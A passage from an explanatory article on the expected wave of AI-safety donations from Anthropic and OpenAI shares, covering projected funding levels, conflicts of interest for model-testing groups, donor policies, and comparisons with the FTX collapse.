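| $740 billion | 13.5% | $100 billion |

The last row shows what it would take to reach the $100 billion a year that Ransohoff thought possible if the companies' values doubled and donors gave faster. Berger called 10 per cent "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that the early years were especially hard to predict. He noted that even $40 billion would add less than 10 per cent to American charitable giving, and was about the size of the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid.

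If new giving totalled $37 billion and 5 per cent of it went to AI safety, the field's funding would double from the level expected in 2026. If new giving totalled $5.6 billion, the same share would be $280 million, about what the OpenAI Foundation alone was expected to give the field in 2026.

### Paying for scrutiny with the companies' own shares

Donors already pay for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies, including Redwood Research's part in the Hugging Face investigation. Berger defended this in his interview with Smith. He argued that governments move more slowly than philanthropists and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He added that the US and UK government institutes had found it hard to keep staff.

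If money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares pays for more AI safety research, the field's budget will rise and fall with the value of the companies that researchers examine. TNW argued that the source is the same whether the money comes from founders, employees or the companies' own budgets. In Anthropic's first three trading sessions, its shares fell from $111.50 at the open on 19 November to $87.64 at the close on 23 November. The value of the founders' pledge fell from about $151 billion to $118 billion, and that drop was more than 17 times the field's expected funding for 2026.

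The shares also create a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor's charitable fund holds $1 billion of Anthropic stock and gives 5 per cent a year, or $50 million, to groups that test AI models. If one of those groups publishes a report that lowers the share price by 10 per cent, the fund loses $100 million, equal to two years of its grants. Even if the donor never complains, the group may hesitate to publish such a report because it knows where its money comes from.

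Selling the shares soon after receiving them would remove this problem for money already given, because its value would no longer depend on what the group found. But the donor would still have an interest in any shares they kept, and the group would still have an interest in future gifts.

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, was formerly at Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. He acknowledged that Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations for the groups that might do these reviews. A group could therefore hold no Anthropic stock and still depend on donations from people who hold a lot of it.

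Research groups differ in how they treat money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from employees of leading AI companies. METR's rule protects its credibility but may also make METR more dependent on other donors.

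Critics expect the new money to favour groups that test models or develop practical safety measures, because their work makes Anthropic look responsible. They expect less to go to groups that want to halt AI development, which threaten its business. One forum commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Berger denied that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between the AI companies.

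A refusal to fund PauseAI is weak evidence of bias, because a funder might doubt that its campaigns work. Bias could also arise without any wish to protect Anthropic. Many employees joined because they think a careful company can build powerful AI more safely than its rivals, so they may sincerely consider research that helps companies more useful than a campaign to stop them. If they all give to similar groups, the field will have more money but not much more variety of opinion. Wenar thought that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks and that the whole industry needed binding ways to enforce accountability.

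Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, have tried to reduce their own conflict of interest. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that they transferred their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This answers the charge that they support AI safety work to make themselves richer, but some conflict remains because a rise in Anthropic's shares would still give the nonprofit more to spend. Because the nonprofit is unnamed, outsiders also can't check whether it has kept the shares, who controls it or which groups it supports. Publishing those facts would make the transfer much more convincing.

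### How the risk differs from FTX

The promises resemble the situation in 2022, when many groups planned around the fortune of one young company, FTX. Anthropic has a much stronger business than FTX appeared to have. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and its value does not rest on misused customer deposits. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, gifts from employees' legitimately earned shares would not face FTX-style clawbacks.

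The money also belongs to more people. FTX's founders controlled nearly all of the Future Fund's money, whereas roughly half of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees take part in its giving programme. They can make different choices and, once the lock-up ends, sell their shares at different times, so the others can continue if one donor loses interest.

However, they are still exposed to the same share price, and other donors to the field also depend on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on a rival of Anthropic, and Chen suspected that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes had also come to rely heavily on AI. A general fall in AI shares could therefore hurt most of the field's main funders at once. In 2022, by contrast, Tallinn and others were able to give more after FTX failed.

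If Anthropic's shares lost 80 per cent of their offer value, the founders' pledge would still be worth $22 billion, and the starting case above would still produce $224 million a year for AI safety, about twice what public records show the main funders giving in 2024. Such a fall would be more dangerous for organisations that had already hired staff expecting $1.1 billion a year. The head of Wild Animal Initiative said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but having several donors gives a group little protection if they all own AI shares.

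Kaufman argued that donors who expect the new money should give more before it arrives. Suppose a research group will receive $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and each doubling of its budget does the same amount of good. An extra $100,000 then does nearly ten times as much good this year as next. If the Anthropic money never comes and the group's budget stays at $1 million, the gift does about as much good in either year, so the donor loses little by giving early. The main exception is a crash that also makes existing donors withdraw, because a donor who had kept some money outside AI shares could then help to replace them.
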